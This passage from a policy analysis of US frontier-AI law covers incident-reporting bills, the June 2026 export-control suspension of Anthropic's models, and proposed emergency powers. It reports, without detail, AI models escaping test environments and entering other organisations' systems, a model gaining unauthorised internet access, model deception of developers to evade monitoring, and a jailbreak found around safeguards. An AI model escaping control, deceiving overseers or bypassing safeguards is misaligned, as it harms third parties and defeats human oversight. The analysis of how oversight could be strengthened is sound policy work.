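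Reports can also help companies avoid repeating one another's failures. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew narrowly avoided a mountain on the approach to Dulles airport near Washington. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. AI developers also make similar mistakes to one another. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' computers.

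As of December 2026, no federal law specifically requires AI developers to report such events.

### What counts as an incident

The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model;
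- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count as a reportable incident. Without this exception, developers would have to file a report whenever their own red-teaming provoked deception. As *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, three of the four kinds of incident require no actual harm. The bill does not define loss of control. A model that copied itself to servers its developer could not reach would clearly qualify, but it is much less clear whether a model would qualify if it opened one forbidden web page before an engineer stopped it.

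California's SB 53 has nearly the same list, but it counts stolen weights and loss of control only if they lead to death or bodily injury. If thieves took the weights of a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, the theft alone would not trigger a report. This is a serious flaw, because a warning is most useful before the thieves use the model.

Representative Trahan's November revisions to the FRONTIER Act added near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses matter because they are far more common than disasters. Suppose five developers each run 2,000 risky tests a year, containment fails in one test in 200, and one failure in 50 harms an outsider. There would be 50 failures a year, only one of which harmed an outsider. Officials who heard only about that one would have little chance of seeing a pattern, and each developer would see only about ten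 failures of its own.

| Text | Reportable events | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Access to, changes to or theft of weights; catastrophic harm; loss of control; some deception of the developer | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | Under secretary of commerce |
| FRONTIER Act, November revisions | Near misses and deception of the developer are included | Duty extends to incidents the developer should have known of | Commerce Department |
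| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous incidents, such as a model's attempt to evade human oversight | Seven days after discovery | Commerce Department |
| SB 53 (California) | Catastrophic harm; theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; some deception of the developer | 15 days after discovery | California Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act (New York), as passed in June 2025 | Critical harm; also theft of weights, unprompted behaviour, unauthorised use or failed controls that show an increased risk of it | 72 hours | State officials |

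Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the third of these texts in June 2026. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists no co-sponsors and no action beyond the bill's referral to a House committee. New York's definition has changed since the legislature passed the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

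The SAFE AI Act would give officials a more direct source of information. Its sponsors outlined the bill on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. An evaluator who saw a model break out of a test network would not have to wait for the company to report it. Evaluators could still miss a weekend theft of model weights or an incident at a customer's office.

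### Knowledge and deadlines

Under the July text, the 72 hours begin when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The developer cannot wait until its investigation is complete, but it can delay the deadline by not looking for incidents. For example, if monitoring software records a model reaching the internet on 1 March and nobody reads the log until 22 March, the report is due on 25 March.

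Trahan's revisions remove the reward for weak monitoring by covering incidents the developer should have known of. If a careful company would have read the log by 3 March, the report might be due on 6 March. But this lets officials judge with hindsight, and a log entry that looks alarming after an incident may have been one of 10,000 similar entries that day. Trahan released only a summary on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The full text should specify what monitoring a developer must have, so that engineers know in advance what they have to notice.

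The June discussion draft gave developers 15 days to report an incident, as California does, and the sponsors cut this to 72 hours in July. Even three days is a long time if a model is still running uncontrolled on other people's computers. A short deadline makes the first report less accurate, but the July text partly solves this by letting developers amend their reports. The first report needs little more than the date, the reason the event counts as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

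### Who receives the reports

The under secretary would have to review every report from a developer. Members of the public could also report incidents, but the under secretary could choose which of those reports to read. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. Under Moran's bill, the Commerce Department would have to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS.

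Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, defended the FRONTIER Act in July by citing a model that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, she called it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Under the July text, however, such an incident would largely stay out of public view, because the under secretary would have to restrict each report to officials who need to know about it. Congress and the president would get a yearly report with anonymised totals, starting no later than 1 January 2028, but the bill's reporting provisions do not require anyone to publish it.

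There are good reasons to keep the details private. A report might describe a security flaw that the company has not yet fixed, and a rival could learn from it how an unreleased model behaves. These reasons do not justify withholding a general warning from other developers. The bill's reporting provisions do not require the under secretary to issue one, so a company could make a mistake that the government had known about for months. The sponsors could fix this by requiring a short alert, without the developer's name, whenever others are likely to have the same weakness.

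Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* to improve how the government tracks and processes AI incidents (U.S. Senate, 2026). In a 2024 bill with the same stated purpose, he proposed a public database of voluntary reports. Such a database would warn more people, but companies would probably leave out their most embarrassing failures.

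### Protection for employees

Employees are often the first to know about an incident, and are sometimes the only people outside management who know. The July bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

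An engineer could report a critical safety incident through the channel for members of the public, but could not use it to report a missing audit. The bill would not stop the company from firing anyone who used the channel, and a confidential report gives limited protection when only four people knew about the incident.

California protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks; an office assistant who saw an alarming email would not qualify. A developer may not punish protected employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists the RAISE Act among the few frameworks without whistleblower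 protections.

### What federal cyber law already requires

The closest federal law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Biden signed in March 2022. It directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write a rule requiring companies in sectors such as energy, finance and information technology to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Companies have no duty to report until that rule takes effect, which had not happened by June 2026. CISA proposed a version in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), the law still had no settled definition of a reportable incident in June 2026.

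Even with a final rule, the law would be a poor fit for AI incidents because it requires reports from the company that suffers an attack. A developer might have to report the theft of its model's weights, but it would not have to report that its model broke into someone else's network unless its own systems had also suffered a major incident.

Some narrower reporting duties already apply. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires companies listed on a stock exchange to publicly disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Defence contractors must report certain breaches to the Pentagon within 72 hours. Neither rule covers a model that escapes from its test environment without damaging its owner's business.

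### Three incidents from 2026

In the first test case, OpenAI's models got past an isolation mechanism and hacked into Hugging Face's systems. This looks like a loss of control under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, so OpenAI would have had 72 hours to tell the under secretary. OpenAI confirmed the breach in July but traced its start to early May. Under the November revisions, officials could have asked whether OpenAI should have noticed it in May. Moran's bill would probably have required a report to the Commerce Department within seven days, because the models had evaded human oversight.

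California's law was in force at the time, but it probably required no report. The breach caused no known death or injury, so OpenAI would have had to report it to the state only if the models had also deceived the company in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Getting past a technical barrier is not necessarily deception. The federal cyber law would at most have required a report from Hugging Face, the victim.

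Anthropic's four cases, in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems, are similar. The July text would probably have required Anthropic to send the under secretary four reports, each within 72 hours of having reason to believe an incident had occurred. The exception for tests would not have covered these cases, because it applies only to deception. In California, the cases would have raised the same difficulty as the Hugging Face breach.

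The third case is closer to the line. OpenAI disclosed in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that a research model had gained limited internet access, and that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. If that was a loss of control, and OpenAI recognised it on the day of the pause, these dates would have applied:

| Text | Would OpenAI have had to report? | Latest date |
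|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Unclear, because the bill does not define loss of control | 23 September |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably, if the model was trying to evade oversight | 27 September |
| SB 53 | No, without an injury or serious deception | 5 October, if it had applied |

The November revisions would very likely have covered this event as a near miss. New York's law was not yet in effect, but under the wording its legislature passed in 2025, all three cases could have counted as critical failures of a developer's controls if they gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI considered the third event serious enough to stop its most important work for 11 days, which is a good argument for a definition that includes it.

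### Too many reports or too few

Broad definitions and short deadlines produce unnecessary reports. In 2018, European privacy law introduced a 72-hour deadline for reporting many data breaches. Four months later, Britain's privacy regulator said its breach line was getting about 500 calls a week, and that after talking to staff, roughly a third of callers decided they had nothing to report. Far fewer companies develop frontier AI than handle personal data, but their models run millions of tasks. If every blocked attempt to open a website counted as a near miss, officials could overlook a report of a serious incident. A better rule would count only events in which a safeguard failed and serious harm could realistically have resulted.

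Under-reporting is probably the greater danger. In 2022 the FBI secretly entered the network of the ransomware group Hive and could see whom it had attacked. Only about 20 per cent of the victims had contacted law enforcement. A developer whose own model had caused a safety incident would have more to hide than these victims did.

A penalty for failing to report an incident is useful only if the government is likely to find out about the incident. Under the July text, a developer that hid an incident for 100 days could owe up to $100 million. If it thought it had a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the expected penalty would be at most $10 million, which might be less than the cost of a delayed release. Protecting employees who report incidents would raise the chance of being caught at little expense, so the lack of protection weakens the reporting system.

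Companies also worry that a report will become evidence against them. A developer that reports stolen weights might reveal that it had ignored the security measures in its safety framework, and the attorneys general who receive the report could sue over that. The SAFE AI Act would add to the risk by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The 2022 cyber law limits this problem because, in most cases, it bars governments from punishing a company using information they got only from its report. The reporting provisions of the July FRONTIER Act contain no such rule.

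Aviation offers a tested compromise between encouraging people to report mistakes and punishing violations. After an airliner crashed near Dulles airport, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports the following year. It removes names and warns the industry about hazards. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports, but because reporting is voluntary, the total does not measure how often mistakes happen.

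Congress could combine the two approaches by requiring companies to report serious incidents and giving limited protection to those that promptly report near misses. CAISI would be well suited to receive the near-miss reports, since it already works with developers and cannot fine them. The protection should not cover the underlying facts, or a reckless developer could escape a lawsuit by reporting its own negligence first.

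## Stopping access to a model under existing law

Even if an incident report shows that a model already in public use is dangerous, no federal law gives an agency a general power to withdraw it. Executive Order 14409 also states that it does not provide for licensing new models. Officials therefore have to rely on laws that Congress passed for other purposes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, and the company switched both off for everyone within hours.

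### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the U.S. government and UK AISI both helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

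Within days, the government learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of those safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a similar account from David Sacks, in which the administration asked the company to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic did not mention any such request in its statement.

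At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model emerging US rules impact global access to frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes. The company disabled both models for all customers that night and left its older models running.

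Anthropic complied but objected to the reasoning. It called the reported weakness narrow and argued that other companies' public models could do the same things. The company wrote that applying this standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but it is a serious one because no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in statute.

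Two weeks later, Lutnick partly relented. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left Fable 5 restricted. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter against the reported technique, though the filter also blocks more harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), government testers at CAISI examined both the new safeguards and the earlier ones, whose reported weakness had prompted the order, and found both extraordinarily strong.

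Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is surprising because the administration had ruled out compulsory preclearance four weeks earlier.

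### How export controls reach a single company

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require licences for exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security usually does this by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can also notify a single company, in a confidential "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public comment. The bureau has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

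Lutnick cited a section of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on the risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for that concern. But the law firm finds no precedent for using these grounds, as the department did, to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

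The order applied inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there as exporting it to that person's home country. If an engineer in Seattle shows a French colleague a controlled jet engine design, their employer has exported the design to France. The rule generally exempts permanent residents, so a Canadian engineer at Anthropic lost access under the order if they were on a temporary work visa, but not if they had a green card.

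A company can hardly ignore such a notice while it argues about the law, because wilfully breaking the act carries up to 20 years in prison, and civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. In February 2026 the chip equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million on that basis, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

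### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

The order did not forbid Americans to use Fable 5, but Anthropic cut them off because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An online account typically shows an email address, a payment card and a rough location, which are not enough to distinguish a German student in Boston from an American one.

Business customers were even harder to deal with. A hospital with 5,000 staff, 200 of them foreign nationals, might use Fable 5 through another company's records program. Anthropic would receive requests from the software company and might not know that the hospital exists. To comply, the hospital would have to check 5,000 passports or residence permits, and the software company would have to block 200 people and prove it to Anthropic. Anthropic could not arrange this for every customer in one evening. It could apply for licences,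 but the department usually takes weeks to decide on one.

The letter of 26 June avoided the problem by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees, so no one had to check passports. That approach works for a list of power companies and banks but not for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

Officials cannot count on this practical difficulty to cause a shutdown next time. A developer that had verified its users' citizenship in advance could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans, including American criminals. Export controls are also poorly suited to a model that escapes its developer's control, since the danger then does not depend on the user's nationality. For an open-weight model, they come too late once people have downloaded copies, and the regulations generally exempt software that is already published.

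### Whether using a model is an export

The order's legality depends on what exactly Anthropic would have exported. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three possibilities:

| What the government might control | Whom the control would reach | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them, and anyone abroad who gets a copy | Well, because weights are technology that a company can hand over |
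| Dangerous answers, such as code for an attack | Foreign users who get past the filters | Arguably, if the answer is information needed to make or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user, whatever they ask | Poorly, because users never receive the technology itself |

Lutnick restricted any use. The bureau had taken the opposite view of ordinary cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown notes were still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use of American technology. The House would have had little reason to pass it if the department already had that power.

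The department's best reply is probably that distillation lets a foreign laboratory with access to a model gradually copy some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with a comparison to ordinary software. A computer converts a program's source code into a form that people can barely read. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from that form, yet the deemed-export rule covers only the source code. The essay argues that if the possibility of recovering source code does not make running a program an export, the possibility of distillation should not make using a model an export. The comparison is good but imperfect, because Chinese developers have reportedly distilled American models on a large scale.

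No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Spencer Fane, whose lawyers represented Legion, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the company dropped the case after access returned. The department's position looks strong for model weights and weak for ordinary use of a model, but the department could still send the same letter to another developer. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of agency action, so a company challenging one would mainly have to argue that the department violated the act itself or the Constitution.

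### Other powers the government could use

The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to demand reports from developers, would be a weak legal basis for keeping a model from the public. The president could more plausibly use it to order a developer to serve the Pentagon before other customers, or to direct scarce computing power to defence work.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president declare an emergency over a foreign threat and then block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury already uses it to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia. But the act protects the exchange of "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers, and it does not cover an American's use of an American model. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rates the act an even weaker basis for the June order than export law. The act is better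 suited to foreign models, because a 2019 order under it covers foreign-made information technology. The government might use that order against a Chinese company's chatbot service.

Purchasing bans affect only the government and its suppliers. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) recounts how Trump told all federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused contract terms allowing use for "any lawful purpose" because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon named Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its models in their government work, and Anthropic challenged this in court. The public could still use the models. The dispute was also about how the government could use them, so it is a poor precedent for removing a model that has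 failed a safety test.

Consumer-protection law can apply to products used by the public. The FTC can act against a practice that causes substantial injury consumers cannot reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the injury. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years, after the FTC accused it of wrongly flagging customers as shoplifters. The FTC could bring a similar case to remove a chatbot that gave children dangerous medical advice. It can ask a judge for an early injunction, but it has to prove its case. A risk of attacks on the power grid is also very different from the injuries the FTC normally deals with.

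Officials can also ask companies to limit a model's release or pause research. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the request of two White House offices. In early December 2026, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report described in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December, they announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks.

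A request can cover research that has not yet led to a product, which formal powers cover poorly or not at all, but companies are not legally required to comply. The companies appear to have done part of what the NSA wanted, but the public cannot tell how much because the agency published neither the request nor its reasons.

### Speed, secrecy and the right to an answer

The case for the June order is that the government had little time. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and a normal rule would have taken months. Publishing the evidence might have shown attackers where to look. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic had also called an earlier Mythos model too dangerous for general release, so officials had reason to take a reported failure seriously.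 Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, wrote that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its product as a munition often enough.

Critics mostly accept that the government needs some power to act quickly, but object to how it used this one. On 18 June four members of Congress, including Obernolte, sent Lutnick 12 questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked which tests he had relied on, whether other public models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what the company would have to do to get the order lifted. A developer needs these answers to obey the law with confidence. More than 80 cybersecurity experts and executives also urged Lutnick to lift the controls, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export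 Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Favouritism is also hard to rule out without published criteria. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Amazon's report gave officials a real security question to consider, so these facts do not prove that they acted out of spite. But Anthropic had no hearing where it could compare its model with its rivals', and no independent body to appeal to.

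Urgency is a good reason to postpone a hearing, but not to deny one altogether. Under aviation law, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's certificate immediately in an emergency. The airline then has 48 hours to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there was an emergency, and the board must decide within five days. On that timetable, Anthropic could have had a ruling by 19 June. Secrecy need not prevent such a review, because a reviewer with a security clearance can examine the evidence in private.

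The order also harmed allies that used Mythos to find flaws in their critical systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that a week earlier, in NSPM-11, Trump had insisted that no company should be able to cut off an AI system on which American forces depend. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country relying on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". In *The Anthropic episode* (2026), Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, rejects the idea that Washington deliberately aimed a "kill switch" at Europe. He is probably right about the motive, but a hospital that loses its security tools is just as exposed whether or not the loss was deliberate. William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict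 controls push foreign buyers towards other suppliers, as they did with satellites and encryption. He also thinks loose controls would let dangerous technology reach China and Russia, and sees no clearly better choice.

The suspension of Fable 5 could encourage or discourage voluntary testing. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, stresses that the government disabled the model even though it had reviewed it before launch. A developer might conclude that giving the government early access offers no protection, and that the flaws it reports could be used against it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the suspension affects industry compliance. Anthropic offered the government more access afterwards, but by then it had gone nearly three weeks without its best public product. Its offer is therefore weak evidence of how openly a developer would cooperate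 if it had a choice.

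## Bills that would let the government block or correct a model

Several bills would give officials powers designed for dangerous AI models, instead of leaving them to rely on export controls, as Lutnick did in June 2026. The mildest is an order to fix one safety failing, and the most demanding is a federal examination of every frontier model before its release.

### Corrective and emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

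Representative Trahan's November revisions to the FRONTIER Act would let the government issue corrective orders, which are binding instructions to fix a named safety failing, and enforce them through penalties and the courts. For example, if an evaluator found that 300 of a developer's employees could copy a model's weights to a laptop, officials could order the developer to limit that access to the 20 who need it. Customers could keep using the model while the developer made the fix, so an order would be much less disruptive than a shutdown and officials would be more willing to use it. Most of the evidence would probably come from evaluators the government would assign to developers.

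A corrective order works only if somebody knows how to fix the problem. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen and every filter has failed, an order to add effective safeguards amounts to an order not to release the model.

The bill's July text has an emergency power for such cases. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending one. The secretary could act in two stages:

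1. A provisional order needs only a preliminary finding and expires after 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to wait.
2. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.

Congress would receive every order, which would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal district court in Washington and the appeals court above it. The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the bill's ordinary penalty, and wilful violations would also be crimes.

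Under the July text, federal officials could restrict a frontier model for imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. That would rule out some improvised orders, but a secretary could avoid the hearing by calling the same danger an export-control problem. The sponsors could address this by stating whether officials may still use export law against a model used in the United States.

### Emergency authority in the SAFE AI Act

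The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would combine permanent safety rules with an emergency power. Jacobs said in her office's November announcement that the government could stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run evaluations, and its staff inside the companies could supply evidence for an emergency order. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties.

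The sponsors promised due process, but their announcement gave no time limits, amounts or route of appeal. Beyer said they were still seeking comments from experts and working with the committees responsible. They published a discussion draft of the full text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

The word "immediate" could keep officials from acting until it is too late. A model that can help make a biological weapon poses little danger to the public while it is on sealed servers, but it becomes dangerous as soon as the developer publishes its weights. The FRONTIER Act's phrase "present or impending" is better because it would clearly cover a release planned for next week.

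A shutdown order also works only if the developer can shut the model down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, by Representatives Nathaniel Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. They introduced it in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), developers of the most advanced models would have to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

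The duty to keep a working off switch would be a useful addition to the other bills. The choice of department is harder to combine with them, because Commerce and Homeland Security could give a developer different orders about the same model. Congress would have to put one department in charge.

### The Senate negotiators' draft

In September 2026, three senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block a model's release without necessarily having to show an emergency. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks.

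The draft would create a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and they had published no text.

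They also disagreed about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Her condition matters because officials would need evidence to block a model, and they would rarely get it if developers tested their own models and sent in summaries.

Cruz wrote that the talks concerned catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. A bill limited to those threats would leave out hacking and loss of control, the two dangers behind the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bipartisan safety bill as early as the following week. The negotiators' draft was not among the three serious frontier bills that Hashim and colleagues counted on 4 December.

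### The Risk Evaluation Act's procedure

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to take part in federal testing before they release a model. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), a statement from Hawley's office, states that the technology's risks "continue to grow unchecked and underreported". The Energy Department, whose laboratories already do secret work on nuclear weapons, would run the testing.

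The text from the U.S. Senate sets out this procedure:

1. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary of energy sets up the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program.
2. Every covered developer joins, including one that has only taken steps to start a training run.
3. The secretary can demand whatever the programme needs, such as the model's code, weights and training data, and details of how the developer built it.
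4. The programme offers classified tests. Its red teams must be about as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and its jailbreaks must match or exceed those it expects in the real world. Where feasible, it also arranges independent assessments.
5. The developer gets a formal report on the risks and safety measures. The programme also develops recommendations for containing the model and reducing the risks.
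6. The developer can release the model if it has taken part and supplied what the secretary requested.

The testers look for "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, deception of the model's operators, weapons risks from foreign adversaries or terrorists, and threats to critical infrastructure. The term also covers serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labour market, which laboratory tests cannot measure well.

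The bill sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that a model could not go on sale until it met the bill's safety criteria, but the ban in the text depends only on whether the developer takes part in the programme. The bill does not define taking part. The Energy Department might argue that a developer has not done so until the tests are finished. If that reading is not adopted, a developer could hand over the weights one day and release the model the next. The ban also has no delayed starting date, so on a literal reading nobody could release a covered model until the department had set up the programme.

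A developer that breaks the rules must pay at least $1 million a day. One that released a model and stayed outside the programme for 30 days would owe at least $30 million. A court might treat the failure to take part and the unlawful release as separate violations, which would double the minimum to $60 million. The bill sets no maximum, but the minimum alone would not deter a company that earned several times as much from the model. The bill also includes no appeal process, although a developer could contest a fine or an unlawful demand in court under general law.

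Under the bill, refusing a request for weights would be a violation even if the developer never releases the model. The government could therefore get access to models that a company uses only internally, if officials know to ask for them. The Energy Department would also hold copies of several companies' most valuable secrets, and the bill sets no security standard for storing them.

The programme is partly meant to help Congress decide what to do next. The secretary must update the plan for permanent oversight every year, and it could include licensing and monitoring of computing hardware. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. The programme must also develop options, including nationalisation, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seems likely to arise. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, by MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction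 from superintelligent AI, welcomes this as a sign that the senators take the danger seriously.

### One dangerous model under the four proposals

Suppose Larkspur, the hypothetical developer, plans to publish the weights of a new model on 22 June 2028. On 1 June it finishes an uplift trial on a harmless stand-in for a step in making a pathogen. Twelve of the 40 novices with the model succeed, compared with 3 of the 40 who have only the internet.

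Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, once Larkspur's licensed verifier concluded that the risk was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce. A provisional order issued on 8 June would last until 23 July, and a final order issued on 23 July would last until 21 October. Larkspur might object that the bill excludes publicly accessible information and that the model only repeats published research. The trial is a good answer, because the novices without the model could find the same research and mostly failed. Under the November revisions, officials could start with a corrective order requiring Larkspur to keep the weights private until it had fixed the problem.

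Under the SAFE AI Act, a government evaluator working at Larkspur might learn of the trial the same day. The regulator would then have to argue that a release three weeks away is an immediate danger. A court might accept that argument, but Larkspur could offer to postpone the release and say that the emergency was over.

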